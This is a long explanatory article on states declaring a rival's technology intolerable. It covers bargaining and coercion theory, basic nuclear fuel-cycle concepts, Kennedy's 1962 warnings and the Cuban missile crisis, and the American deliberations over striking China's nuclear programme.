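# Declaring a rival's technology intolerable, from nuclear weapons to superintelligence

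## What it means to declare a technology intolerable

Governments sometimes announce that they will not let a particular rival acquire a technology, and signal that they may use force to prevent it. President Kennedy gave such a warning in September 1962 about Soviet missiles in Cuba. American and Israeli leaders have given similar warnings about an Iranian nuclear weapon for more than two decades, and in February 2026 their countries went to war with Iran. The technology has usually been the nuclear bomb, or the means to make or deliver it.

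Statements of this kind are unusual deterrent threats because they forbid having something, rather than an act such as an invasion. An invasion happens openly on a particular day and does its harm as it happens, whereas acquiring a weapon may take twenty years, mostly out of sight, and the weapon harms nobody in that time. The state that makes the threat (the declarer) therefore has to choose a trigger, an observable act or level of capability that will count as crossing the line, and make it clear to the state it is addressing (the target). Politicians and journalists use the term "red line" for a stated limit with a punitive or forcible response promised for crossing it.

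### Why fight over a weapon nobody has used

A state might fight over a rival's weapon because it fears the rival will fire it. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives another reason, which applies even if the rival never intends to fire it. The rival is gaining power and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

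Fearon's model has two states dividing something of value, say influence over a region, in one period after another. The whole of it is worth 1 in each period, and both states value the next period's gains at a fraction δ (delta) of this period's. The rising state makes demands. The declining state can accept them or go to war, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 now and will be p2, a larger number, from the next period onward. Once it has the better odds it will demand more, up to the point where its rival would only just rather yield than fight. It can promise today to ask for less, but nobody can enforce the promise. The declining state, whose cost of war is c, does better to attack at once when

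δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)²

With p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and c = 1, war now is worth 6 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 1.9, even if the rising state hands over the entire stake in the first period, because the declining state will get only a tenth of it from the second period on. A permanent split of 65 to 35 in the declining state's favour would be worth 6.5 to it and 3.5 to the rising state, which can expect less than 3 from a war. Both would prefer that split to fighting, but they can't secure it because the rising state would go back on it as soon as the odds had moved.

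This argument does not depend on hatred or a misreading of anyone's motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given it lasting leverage over the United States. Fearon is careful not to overstate how much this logic explains on its own. In 1914, fear of growing Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk a general war, but at the start of the crisis they still seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

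The argument fits weapons better than most things states quarrel over. Fearon extends it to strategic territory, which states dispute and which also strengthens its holder in the next dispute. He finds that war follows only where the smallest possible transfer produces a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning a war. A first nuclear bomb comes close to meeting that condition. Powell (2006) shows that much the same mechanism explains preventive wars, attacks launched to gain the advantage of going first, and quarrels over objects that change future bargaining power.

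A weapons programme also differs from economic growth in that a government chooses it and can stop it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models that choice. If the declarer can see perfectly whether the target is investing in new weapons, there is peace, because the target knows it would be attacked before the weapons were ready and so doesn't invest. If the declarer can't see well, the target may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them only once it has them. The declarer knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear programme over time and finds that the state watching it holds off attacking until a bomb seems imminent. What happens then depends a good deal on chance. The target may get a bomb by surprise, or the watching state may start a war by mistake.

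### Threats and the promise inside them

The standard terms for such threats come from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, from what Schelling named compellence, a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what has already begun. A state that deters sets up its defences and waits, indefinitely if the threat works, and the other side decides whether to force a clash. A state that compels must itself start something and keep it going until the other side gives way. It needs a deadline, or the other side can keep delaying, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply but not so much that the demand can be ignored. It also has to say how far the other side must go back, a question that deterrence mostly avoids because "stop where you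 are" is clear enough.

A ban on possession tends to shift from deterrence to compellence. Before a programme exists, the declarer can wait. Once the centrifuges are running or the missiles are ashore, the same ban requires the target to reverse course, and the declarer must make the next move. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, an analysis from a Brazilian foreign-policy institute, describes American policy before the 2026 war as making this shift, with a growing burden on Washington and no compliance from Iran. The shift is easy to miss because the target can advance in small steps. Schelling compares such "salami tactics" to a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades.

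A state can threaten denial, which means making a rival's project fail, for instance by bombing a reactor. It can also threaten punishment, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets, that would leave the rival worse off even if the project succeeded. *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique of a plan to deter rival AI projects by sabotage, notes that strategists often regard denial as more stable and less escalatory, but that the threat is much weaker if an attack can only delay the project, which is also true of reactors.

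A preventive strike aims to stop a future threat when no enemy attack is imminent, whereas a pre-emptive strike tries to get ahead of an attack that the striker believes is about to come. The declarations in this history imply preventive strikes, whatever term they use.

Every such threat also carries a promise, which Schelling calls the assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "and if you stop I won't," because a target that expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. In deterrence, the target sees the promise kept each day that it stays put and nobody fires. Compellence requires the target to give something up before it has any such evidence, and then trust that the declarer won't come back for more.

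### Why say it in public

A government could deliver its warning privately, through an ambassador, but the other side learns nothing from a warning that a bluffing government could give just as easily. Fearon argues that if a firm announcement were enough to make the other side back off, every government would make one, including those with no intention of fighting, and the other side would learn to ignore them. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and Berlin discounted the warning.

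A warning is informative only if a bluffing government would hesitate to give it. A government can meet this condition by moving troops, building weapons, signing an alliance, or giving the warning where its own citizens can hear. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, called the audience cost, which grows the longer the confrontation goes on in public. The adversary can therefore infer that a leader who keeps escalating in public probably means the warning.

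The size of these costs in practice is disputed. Leaders usually avoid threats that leave them no way out, and voters may care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what a leader said earlier. Fearon also points out that costly signals do not remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may increase it, since a signal often persuades because it creates a real risk of fighting. A leader who has made it hard to back down may still find it hard after the evidence turns out to be weaker than it looked.

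### The two decisions in numbers

Two simple inequalities hold most of this together, one for each side. The declarer strikes if

q × r × L > C

Here q is the chance that the project is what it seems to be, and r is the amount by which a strike would lower the project's chance of success. If bombing would lower that chance from 90 to 40 per cent, r is 0.5. L is the declarer's loss if the project succeeds, and C is its loss from striking, including retaliation and diplomatic damage. With q = 0.8, r = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 30, qrL is 40, which exceeds C, so the declarer strikes. If the intelligence is as likely to be wrong as right, q is 0.5 and qrL falls to 25, so the declarer does not strike. The break-even point is q = 0.6.

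Audience costs shift that point. If a leader who has drawn a public red line would lose 10 by failing to act on it, the expected loss from inaction rises from 25 to 35. That is more than the 30 lost by striking, so coin-toss evidence is now enough to favor a strike. The public commitment makes the threat more believable, but it also makes the declarer more likely to attack a project it has misjudged.

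The inequality is a simplification, and its crudest part is that it takes q as given. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target anticipates the response when deciding whether to build, so the chance that a suspicious project is real depends partly on how frightening the threat is and how well the declarer can observe the target. They compare the effect of the new weapons on future bargaining with the cost of a preventive war. In the longer version of the model, the target can try again a fixed number of periods after a war. They find that better information makes preventive wars rarer and reduces the share that are mistakes.

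The target's decision has a different shape. It holds back if

(s_d − s_c) × H > (1 − s_d) × G

The target does better by complying with the red line when (s_d − s_c)H > (1 − s_d)G. Here s_d is the chance that it will be struck and stopped if it defies the red line, s_c is the chance that it will be struck even if it complies, H is the harm a strike would do, and G is what the target gains if it acquires the weapon. The left side is the expected harm that compliance avoids, and the right side is the expected gain that compliance gives up. Suppose s_d = 0.7, H = 60 and G = 50. If the target puts s_c at 0.1, the comparison is 36 against 15 and it holds back. If it puts s_c at 0.5, the comparison is 12 against 15 and it goes ahead. The declarer's bombers and its willingness to use them are the same in both cases, but in the second the target has less assurance that complying will spare it. If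 s_c is as high as s_d, the left side is zero, and the target will go ahead for any gain as long as it has some chance of succeeding.

Strengthening the threat doesn't always help, because the same measures can weaken the assurance. With s_d = 0.7 and s_c = 0.4, the target narrowly prefers to hold back (18 against 15). If the declarer then moves a bomber fleet within range, the chance of being stopped, s_d, rises to 0.8. But if the target also reads the fleet as a sign that an attack is coming whatever it does, s_c rises to 0.65, and the target goes ahead (9 against 10). Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma and uses it to explain the poor record of American threats. They have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts, which is hard to explain if strength and resolve are what matter. Pauly also counted the threats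 and assurances in published American national security strategies since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

Pauly gives three reasons why a target might put s_c high even when the declarer is sincere. The declarer may have other grievances, so yielding on weapons would not relieve the pressure. A second hostile state may be able to attack on its own. A concession may also reveal past misdeeds that the declarer did not know about, leading to new demands. All three are common in nuclear disputes. An imperfect assurance can still be enough, though, because a target facing a severe enough threat may accept a considerable risk that the declarer will break its word.

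*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) provides some experimental support. In the study, 1,028 Americans read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had made further demands. A stronger China made the threats more believable and the assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable, and people were readier to accept the demand when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Because the respondents were citizens answering a questionnaire rather than a cabinet under threat of bombing, the study supports the direction of these effects better than their size. It also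 does not rule out another explanation for why weak states defy strong ones, which is that they want a reputation for toughness to discourage the next demand. Cebul and colleagues consider this explanation needlessly complicated, because a target that expects the next demand regardless gains nothing by giving in to the present one.

### The nuclear basics

In nuclear cases, q, r and s_d depend on how states make bombs. A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and there are two practical ways to produce it.

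The first route uses uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, now usually in centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter. The second route uses plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To get plutonium for weapons, a state must remove the used fuel, dissolve it and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. The two routes present an attacker with different problems, because a reactor is a large, fixed building that gives off heat, whereas a centrifuge plant can sit in an ordinary-looking hall or under a mountain.

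Four enrichment levels come up often. Fuel for most power reactors contains about 4 per cent uranium-235. At 20 per cent, the level of some research-reactor fuel, uranium is officially "highly enriched". Uranium at 60 per cent has few civilian uses, and about 90 per cent is weapons-grade. Most of the work of enrichment comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant must remove about 825 of the others. Reaching 20 per cent means removing another 140, going from 20 to 60 per cent about 23 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent only about 4. Measured by centrifuge work rather than atoms removed, roughly two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade is complete at 4 per cent, and about nine-tenths at 20 per cent.

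As a rule of thumb, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear facilities, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one bomb. It calls this amount a significant quantity. About 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium metal contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as does about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A skilled designer could build a bomb with less.

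Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It shrinks as the state adds centrifuges, accumulates enriched uranium or raises the level of enrichment. It doesn't include the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, which involves casting and shaping the metal, building the explosive assembly around it and, for a missile warhead, making the device small and tough enough to fly. That work can take months or years, and much of it can be done in small buildings that are hard to find. A state that has the materials and skills to build a bomb quickly, but has not built one, has a threshold capability. The United States and Israel disagreed for years about whether a red line should forbid the finished weapon or the capability.

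The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may develop peaceful nuclear energy if they accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so a member can move a long way towards a bomb while under inspection, and can leave the treaty on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

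The IAEA's inspectors use cameras, seals and samples to check each state's accounts of its nuclear material. Their access to places a state has not declared is limited unless the state has accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. If the agency's governing board finds a state in breach of its obligations, it can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The agency has no means of using force, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action.

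## Kennedy's warnings over Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly shipping some of its nuclear weapons to Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. Cuba was not trying to build a bomb of its own, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was still six years away. Fidel Castro's government had good reason to want protection, because the United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow him. President Kennedy warned twice in September 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba, before he knew that any were on their way.

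### What Kennedy ruled out

On 29 August a U-2, an American spy plane, photographed eight sites for anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba. The missiles had a range of about 25 miles, so they could not reach the United States. But midterm elections were due in November, and two Republican senators, Kenneth Keating and Bourke Hickenlooper, were accusing the administration of hiding a Soviet missile base. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* of 31 August, McGeorge Bundy advised Kennedy to distinguish sharply in public between what the Soviets were doing and "what we would not tolerate". Bundy had military reasons for this advice, but also a domestic one, which was that the distinction would help Kennedy explain why he was not going to war over anti-aircraft missiles.

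Kennedy secretly taped the meetings on 4 September at which his advisers argued over the wording of his warning, and Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001) contains the transcripts. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wanted to name surface-to-surface missiles because he thought Moscow would find it much harder to install them after an explicit warning. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, preferred general language, saying that naming nuclear missiles might cause a panic and that a vaguer warning would let the Soviets hold back without losing face. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, opposed any firm statement until the group had agreed what it would do if the Soviets ignored it, since members of Congress could use the president's words "as a lever". Cuba already had Soviet fighter aircraft that somebody might call offensive. Douglas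 Dillon, the treasury secretary, said he didn't know what an offensive weapon was, and the president's answer was ground-to-ground missiles.

In the *Statement on Cuba* (1962), which the White House released that evening, Kennedy disclosed the anti-aircraft missiles and said about 3,500 Soviet military technicians were in Cuba or on their way there. He said there was no evidence of Soviet combat forces or bases, of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", or of any other significant offensive capability. He warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were.

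Nine days later, at *The President's News Conference* of 13 September (1962), Kennedy added to the list and made the threat more explicit. The United States would do "whatever must be done" if the build-up endangered its security, including its naval base at Guantánamo, its passage to the Panama Canal or its launch site at Cape Canaveral. It would do the same if Cuba used force against a neighbour or became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union". When a reporter asked whether it would take an overt act, Kennedy made clear that the United States would act if Cuba merely had the capacity for offensive action against it, but he did not say how. He also said that an invasion was neither required nor justified at present, and complained of "loose talk" about one.

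Congress wanted to go further than Kennedy had. He had asked it for authority to call up reservists and told reporters he would be glad to see it pass a resolution on Cuba. Before the end of September, the Senate passed one by 86 votes to 1 and the House by 384 to 7. The votes put both parties on record as determined to prevent a threatening foreign-backed military capability on the island.

### A warning that came too late to deter

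Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had won his colleagues' approval for the missile plan in late May, and the ships began to sail in July. On 4 September, Marshall Carter, the acting head of the CIA, told congressional leaders that about 65 shipments of military or related cargo had gone to Cuba since mid-July. Naftali and Zelikow note that nuclear missiles were already on their way when Robert Kennedy argued that a warning would discourage Moscow from sending them. The first missiles reached Cuba around mid-September, close to the date of the second warning.

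Robert Kennedy's argument was about deterrence. It would have suited the spring, when Khrushchev could have complied by doing nothing, without revealing that he had considered anything else. By September, he could comply only by recalling ships, breaking an agreement with Castro and abandoning an operation that would eventually bring more than 40,000 Soviet troops to Cuba. A warning meant to deter him now amounted to compellence, a demand to undo something, although nobody in the Cabinet Room knew it. President Kennedy had set no deadline and asked for no withdrawal because he thought there was nothing to withdraw.

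Kennedy's warning of 4 September may have made the deployment more dangerous. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in the Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev responded by adding short-range nuclear weapons to the shipments. On 11 September his government announced that it had no need to place missiles outside the Soviet Union.

Soon after Kennedy's advisers learned of the missiles, they worked out that the Soviets had probably decided to send them before he issued his warnings. In Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Bundy makes this point to the president, and Dillon replies that the Soviets hadn't changed their decision. Kennedy later wonders whether the mistake was not saying before the summer that the United States would act.

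He would have had to say it without evidence. A declassified intelligence memorandum published by The Black Vault dates the first signs of the deployment to late July, two months after Moscow's decision. If a government waits for signs of a project before warning against it, the project's backers can easily have committed themselves already.

### What the spy planes found and missed

From 29 August until 14 October, the United States took no photographs of the part of western Cuba where its analysts would later find the missiles. A flight on 5 September covered the centre and east of the island and found three more anti-aircraft sites, but cloud hid much of the east. Flights were limited partly for diplomatic reasons. On 30 August a U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and on 8 September, according to *Monday, September 10, 1962*, another disappeared over China on a joint mission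 with Taiwan. Rusk and Bundy then asked the CIA to plan its flights over Cuba to reduce the risk of an incident. Officials also feared that the new anti-aircraft missiles, which Kennedy had publicly tolerated, would shoot down a U-2, and this fear helped keep the missiles he had forbidden hidden.

Expectations mattered too. An intelligence estimate of 19 September concluded that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage from missiles in Cuba, but that sending them would break with its past caution. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed because he could not see why Moscow would defend the island so heavily unless it had something there to protect. But he was on his honeymoon in France from 23 August to 23 September, according to the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*.

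The flight that photographed the missile sites spent only 12 minutes over Cuba. W. W. Norton's *Wednesday, October 10, 1962* calls it high-risk because its route passed close to known anti-aircraft sites and the Soviets might have built others since August. Kennedy heard the results on the morning of 16 October. That evening Carter told him that the photographs showed three sites with four launchers each. He said the sites could have between 16 and 24 missiles with a range of roughly 1,100 miles, and that all of them might be ready to fire within two weeks.

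Soviet officials continued to deny putting offensive missiles in Cuba. On 18 October the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy at the White House that Soviet aid was purely for Cuba's defence, and Kennedy did not reveal that he knew about the missiles. Four days later, in the television address that McGraw Hill reprints, Kennedy quoted that assurance and the Soviet statement of 11 September and called both false.

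Analysts studying the photographs had found no store of nuclear warheads, which Bundy thought "very queer", but a ship carrying warheads had docked on 4 October. The Soviet forces also had about a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, including cruise missiles that could hit Guantánamo and rockets for use against an invading army. Washington did not know about these warheads, and McNamara learned of them only in 1992. Historians disagree about how much freedom the Soviet commander had to use them, although on 27 October Moscow explicitly forbade him to do so without permission.

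These gaps affected Kennedy's estimate of C, the harm from striking, more than his estimate of q in the inequality given earlier. The photographs left little doubt that the project was real, so q was close to 1. But C was far higher than anyone advising Kennedy could have known, because an invasion force might have landed in range of nuclear weapons.

### Did the warning trap its author?

On the evening of 16 October, Bundy asked how gravely the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara said the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had answered "Substantially", but his own view was "Not at all". Kennedy seemed inclined to agree with McNamara, since the Soviets already had enough weapons to blow the country up. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he said. But he had said the opposite, and he thought the risks would grow if Khrushchev went ahead and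 the United States did nothing.

After Kennedy left the room, the tape recorded McNamara telling the others that he saw no military problem and that this was "primarily a domestic political problem". He repeated the president's words from the 13 September news conference almost exactly: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" He suggested keeping Cuba under constant surveillance, searching ships for further weapons and threatening the Soviet Union with a full nuclear strike if the missiles ever looked ready for launch. He explained that he had put this package together to meet "the action requirement of that paragraph". An early version of the quarantine was thus an attempt to find a limited action that would honour Kennedy's statement. Six weeks earlier, McNamara had warned against making such a commitment without a plan.

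Such direct evidence of a leader feeling bound by his own threat is rare, but it doesn't prove that the threat was the only reason to act. Congressional pressure had helped to produce the first statement. Kennedy had also seen a military difficulty before he issued any warning, telling his advisers on 4 September that a ground-to-ground missile with a nuclear warhead would be "the real deterrent" to an American attack on Cuba. On 16 October he worried that the Soviets would build up the base until it was too dangerous to attack, and then put pressure on West Berlin, the Western-held enclave inside East Germany. Robert Kennedy imagined Castro threatening to fire the missiles if American troops went into Venezuela.

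McNamara's military judgement was also a minority view. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the government's lower-level intelligence experts all thought missiles in Cuba would materially improve the Soviet position. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but plenty of shorter-range ones that could do so from Cuba.

Graham Allison, then dean of Harvard's Kennedy School, told The Harvard Crimson (1983) that the tapes showed how quickly President Kennedy decided that the missiles had to go, and by military means. That speed does not settle whether he was trapped by a promise or simply thought the missiles dangerous, since he would have reacted the same way in either case.

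Kennedy would probably have had to respond even if he had said nothing in September. But the warnings made inaction, which McNamara considered militarily tolerable, much more damaging. They did not commit him to bombing, because he had promised only to act. He had also drawn the line where he didn't expect to have to defend it, so the promise had seemed to carry little risk in September. On 16 October he admitted that not many of his advisers had thought Khrushchev would put such missiles in Cuba.

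### From air strike to quarantine

Kennedy first leaned towards an air strike. McNamara estimated that attacking the missiles alone would need at least 50 to 100 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). A wider attack on airfields, radar and anti-aircraft sites might take 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days, and an invasion would need between 90,000 and more than 150,000 troops.

Bundy liked the smallest strike because "the punishment fits the crime", and it would do only what Kennedy had publicly warned of. The Joint Chiefs thought it so dangerous that they would rather have done nothing, since it would give up surprise and leave Cuba with aircraft that could hit back at Florida. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, also could not promise to destroy every missile. Even a successful raid might only have delayed the deployment. Robert Kennedy asked what would stop the Soviets from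 bringing in more missiles six months later, and McNamara conceded that a blockade would have to follow any limited strike.

On 19 October the Joint Chiefs pressed for a surprise attack. In the tape quoted by History News Network, Kennedy replied that the Soviets might take Berlin in return and leave him with no response but nuclear weapons. General Curtis LeMay of the air force argued that weakness in Cuba would invite pressure on Berlin.

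The National Security Council met the next day. *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026) records that McNamara opposed an ultimatum backed by the threat of an air attack as too risky. He acknowledged that a blockade would take a long time, and said the missiles would leave only if the United States was prepared to offer something in return. The council was therefore discussing a concession before Kennedy had made any public demand.

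On 22 October Kennedy revealed the missiles on television, demanded their removal and announced a naval "quarantine" on offensive weapons bound for Cuba. He chose the word carefully, since he had told congressional leaders in September that a blockade was an act of war. The quarantine took effect on 24 October. That day the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based long-range missiles, went to Defcon 2, the alert level just below the one for nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) includes LeMay's memorandum on the decision.

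The threat to stop ships worked quickly at sea. Soviet ships turned back, and the navy let the tanker *Bucharest* pass after it reported that it was carrying petroleum. But the quarantine could only block further deliveries. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, where work on the sites continued. The title of an intelligence note of 25 October, in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, describes the Soviets as seeking an end to the quarantine "While Missiles Stay". To get the missiles removed, Kennedy had to rely on the threat of an air strike or invasion, for which American forces were visibly preparing.

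### The exchange of letters and the secret trade

Khrushchev wrote privately on 26 October, suggesting that the weapons could be withdrawn if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also required Kennedy to remove the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey. These missiles had already embarrassed the president. On 16 October he had said that Khrushchev's move was like suddenly putting large numbers of medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be very dangerous, and Bundy had reminded him that the United States had done so.

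In public Kennedy refused to link the missiles in Cuba to the American Jupiters in Turkey. The White House (1962) answered the broadcast by saying that the immediate threat in Cuba had to be dealt with first. That evening Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev accepting the earlier offer, a withdrawal under United Nations supervision in exchange for a pledge not to invade. Meanwhile Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him privately that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. He also said that the president needed an answer the next day. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles and return them to the Soviet Union.

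Kennedy's promise not to invade gave the Soviet side the assurance that his September warnings had lacked. He had said in September that an invasion was not justified, but the CIA was then running a sabotage campaign against Castro. Even on 16 October, after learning of the missiles, Kennedy held off on mining Cuban waters but let other sabotage inside Cuba go ahead. Castro and Khrushchev could reasonably suspect that the United States would attack Cuba even if it had no missiles. The new pledge was imperfect, because Castro refused the inspections it depended on and the two governments never put it into a formal treaty. It was still stronger than the September statement, because Kennedy had given it to Khrushchev in writing and published it.

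Dillon's question about the meaning of "offensive" arose again after the settlement. Washington insisted that the word also covered Soviet IL-28 light bombers, and Khrushchev, who had thought he was giving up only missiles, resisted for three weeks. At *The President's News Conference* of 20 November (1962), Kennedy announced that the bombers would leave within 30 days and that he was lifting the quarantine. The loose wording had let him demand more after Khrushchev had yielded, which is what a target of compellence fears. Kennedy did not try to remove the entire Soviet presence. Early in 1963 he told reporters that about 4,500 Soviet personnel had left, but that equipment and technicians remained. By then Moscow had also withdrawn its short-range nuclear warheads, which Washington had not asked for because it did not know they were in Cuba.

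The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles and bombers without a war, but several incidents that neither leader had ordered could have started one. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's authorisation and killed its pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia that day, and American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the chance of war between one in three and even.

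The Jupiters left Turkey by the end of April 1963. In Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, published in 1969, he tells Dobrynin that there can be no deal over them. Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted twenty years later that he had cut the plain account of the bargain. A historian of the tapes has since argued, at History News Network, that nobody should still treat the memoir as a reliable record of the White House meetings. For more than two decades, the public account of the best-known successful red line left out one of the two concessions that had helped it succeed.

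## Programmes that were opposed and then accepted: China, Pakistan and North Korea

On 10 January 1963, less than three months after Khrushchev agreed to take his missiles out of Cuba, McGeorge Bundy told the CIA director, John McCone, that the two issues that mattered most to President Kennedy were Cuba and China's nuclear programme. Bundy said Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics so much that "it would be intolerable", and that he wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up the attempt. Twenty-one months later China tested a bomb, and the United States did nothing to prevent it. American presidents later set limits for Pakistan and North Korea. Both countries crossed them, and again the United States did not use force.

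### China: a red line considered and dropped

Neither Kennedy nor his successor, Lyndon Johnson, publicly threatened to stop China from getting a bomb. Kennedy came closest on 1 August 1963, when he told reporters of a "menacing situation" and said he would like to take steps to make a nuclear-armed China less likely. China is therefore a comparison case, because the American government never declared a red line, though it had strong reasons to do so and studied the force that might have backed one.

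Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the episode from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Mao Zedong had ordered the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. A second crisis there in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced him he had been right. American pressure was therefore one reason China wanted a bomb.

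Kennedy hoped for help from the Soviet Union, which was quarrelling bitterly with China. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that using overt force was "unrealistic", since China might retaliate and would not necessarily keep any promise made under duress. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because the countries without such weapons were the ones that shouted loudest.

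Kennedy also thought about acting secretly. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered him musing that an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) treats Foster's recollections as evidence that senior officials would even have arranged with Moscow for an "accidental" bombing. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the site at Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another Bay of Pigs.

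Bundy later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963. It needed so many sorties that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was studying how much harm a Chinese bomb would do, which nobody had examined in detail. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia. He judged that China would be most unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless it was under serious attack, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. He thought the main danger was political, since China's neighbours might feel they had to accommodate it, and that Washington could counter this with reassurance and conventional forces.

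In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the use of force. He concluded that an American air attack would need too many sorties to destroy the targets completely, and that a team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could do great damage but could not destroy them completely either. Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Destroying the plants would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from following, but Johnson judged that this benefit did not justify the risk.

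American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that Johnson described as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". The Lanzhou plant had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. If Taiwan's commandos had destroyed Baotou, China would still have had its source of bomb material. Satellite photographs from early August 1964 showed a tower at the Lop Nur test site. Later that month the CIA concluded that the site could be ready within two months, but it still predicted no test before 1965 because it believed China lacked the material.

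On 4 September 1964 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, suggested that Dean Rusk hint in a speech at preventive action against the Chinese plants. This would have been a public warning much like Kennedy's over Cuba, about six weeks before the test. Robert Johnson objected that the warning would help the Chinese foil an attack, frighten other countries and give Beijing a justification for its bomb.

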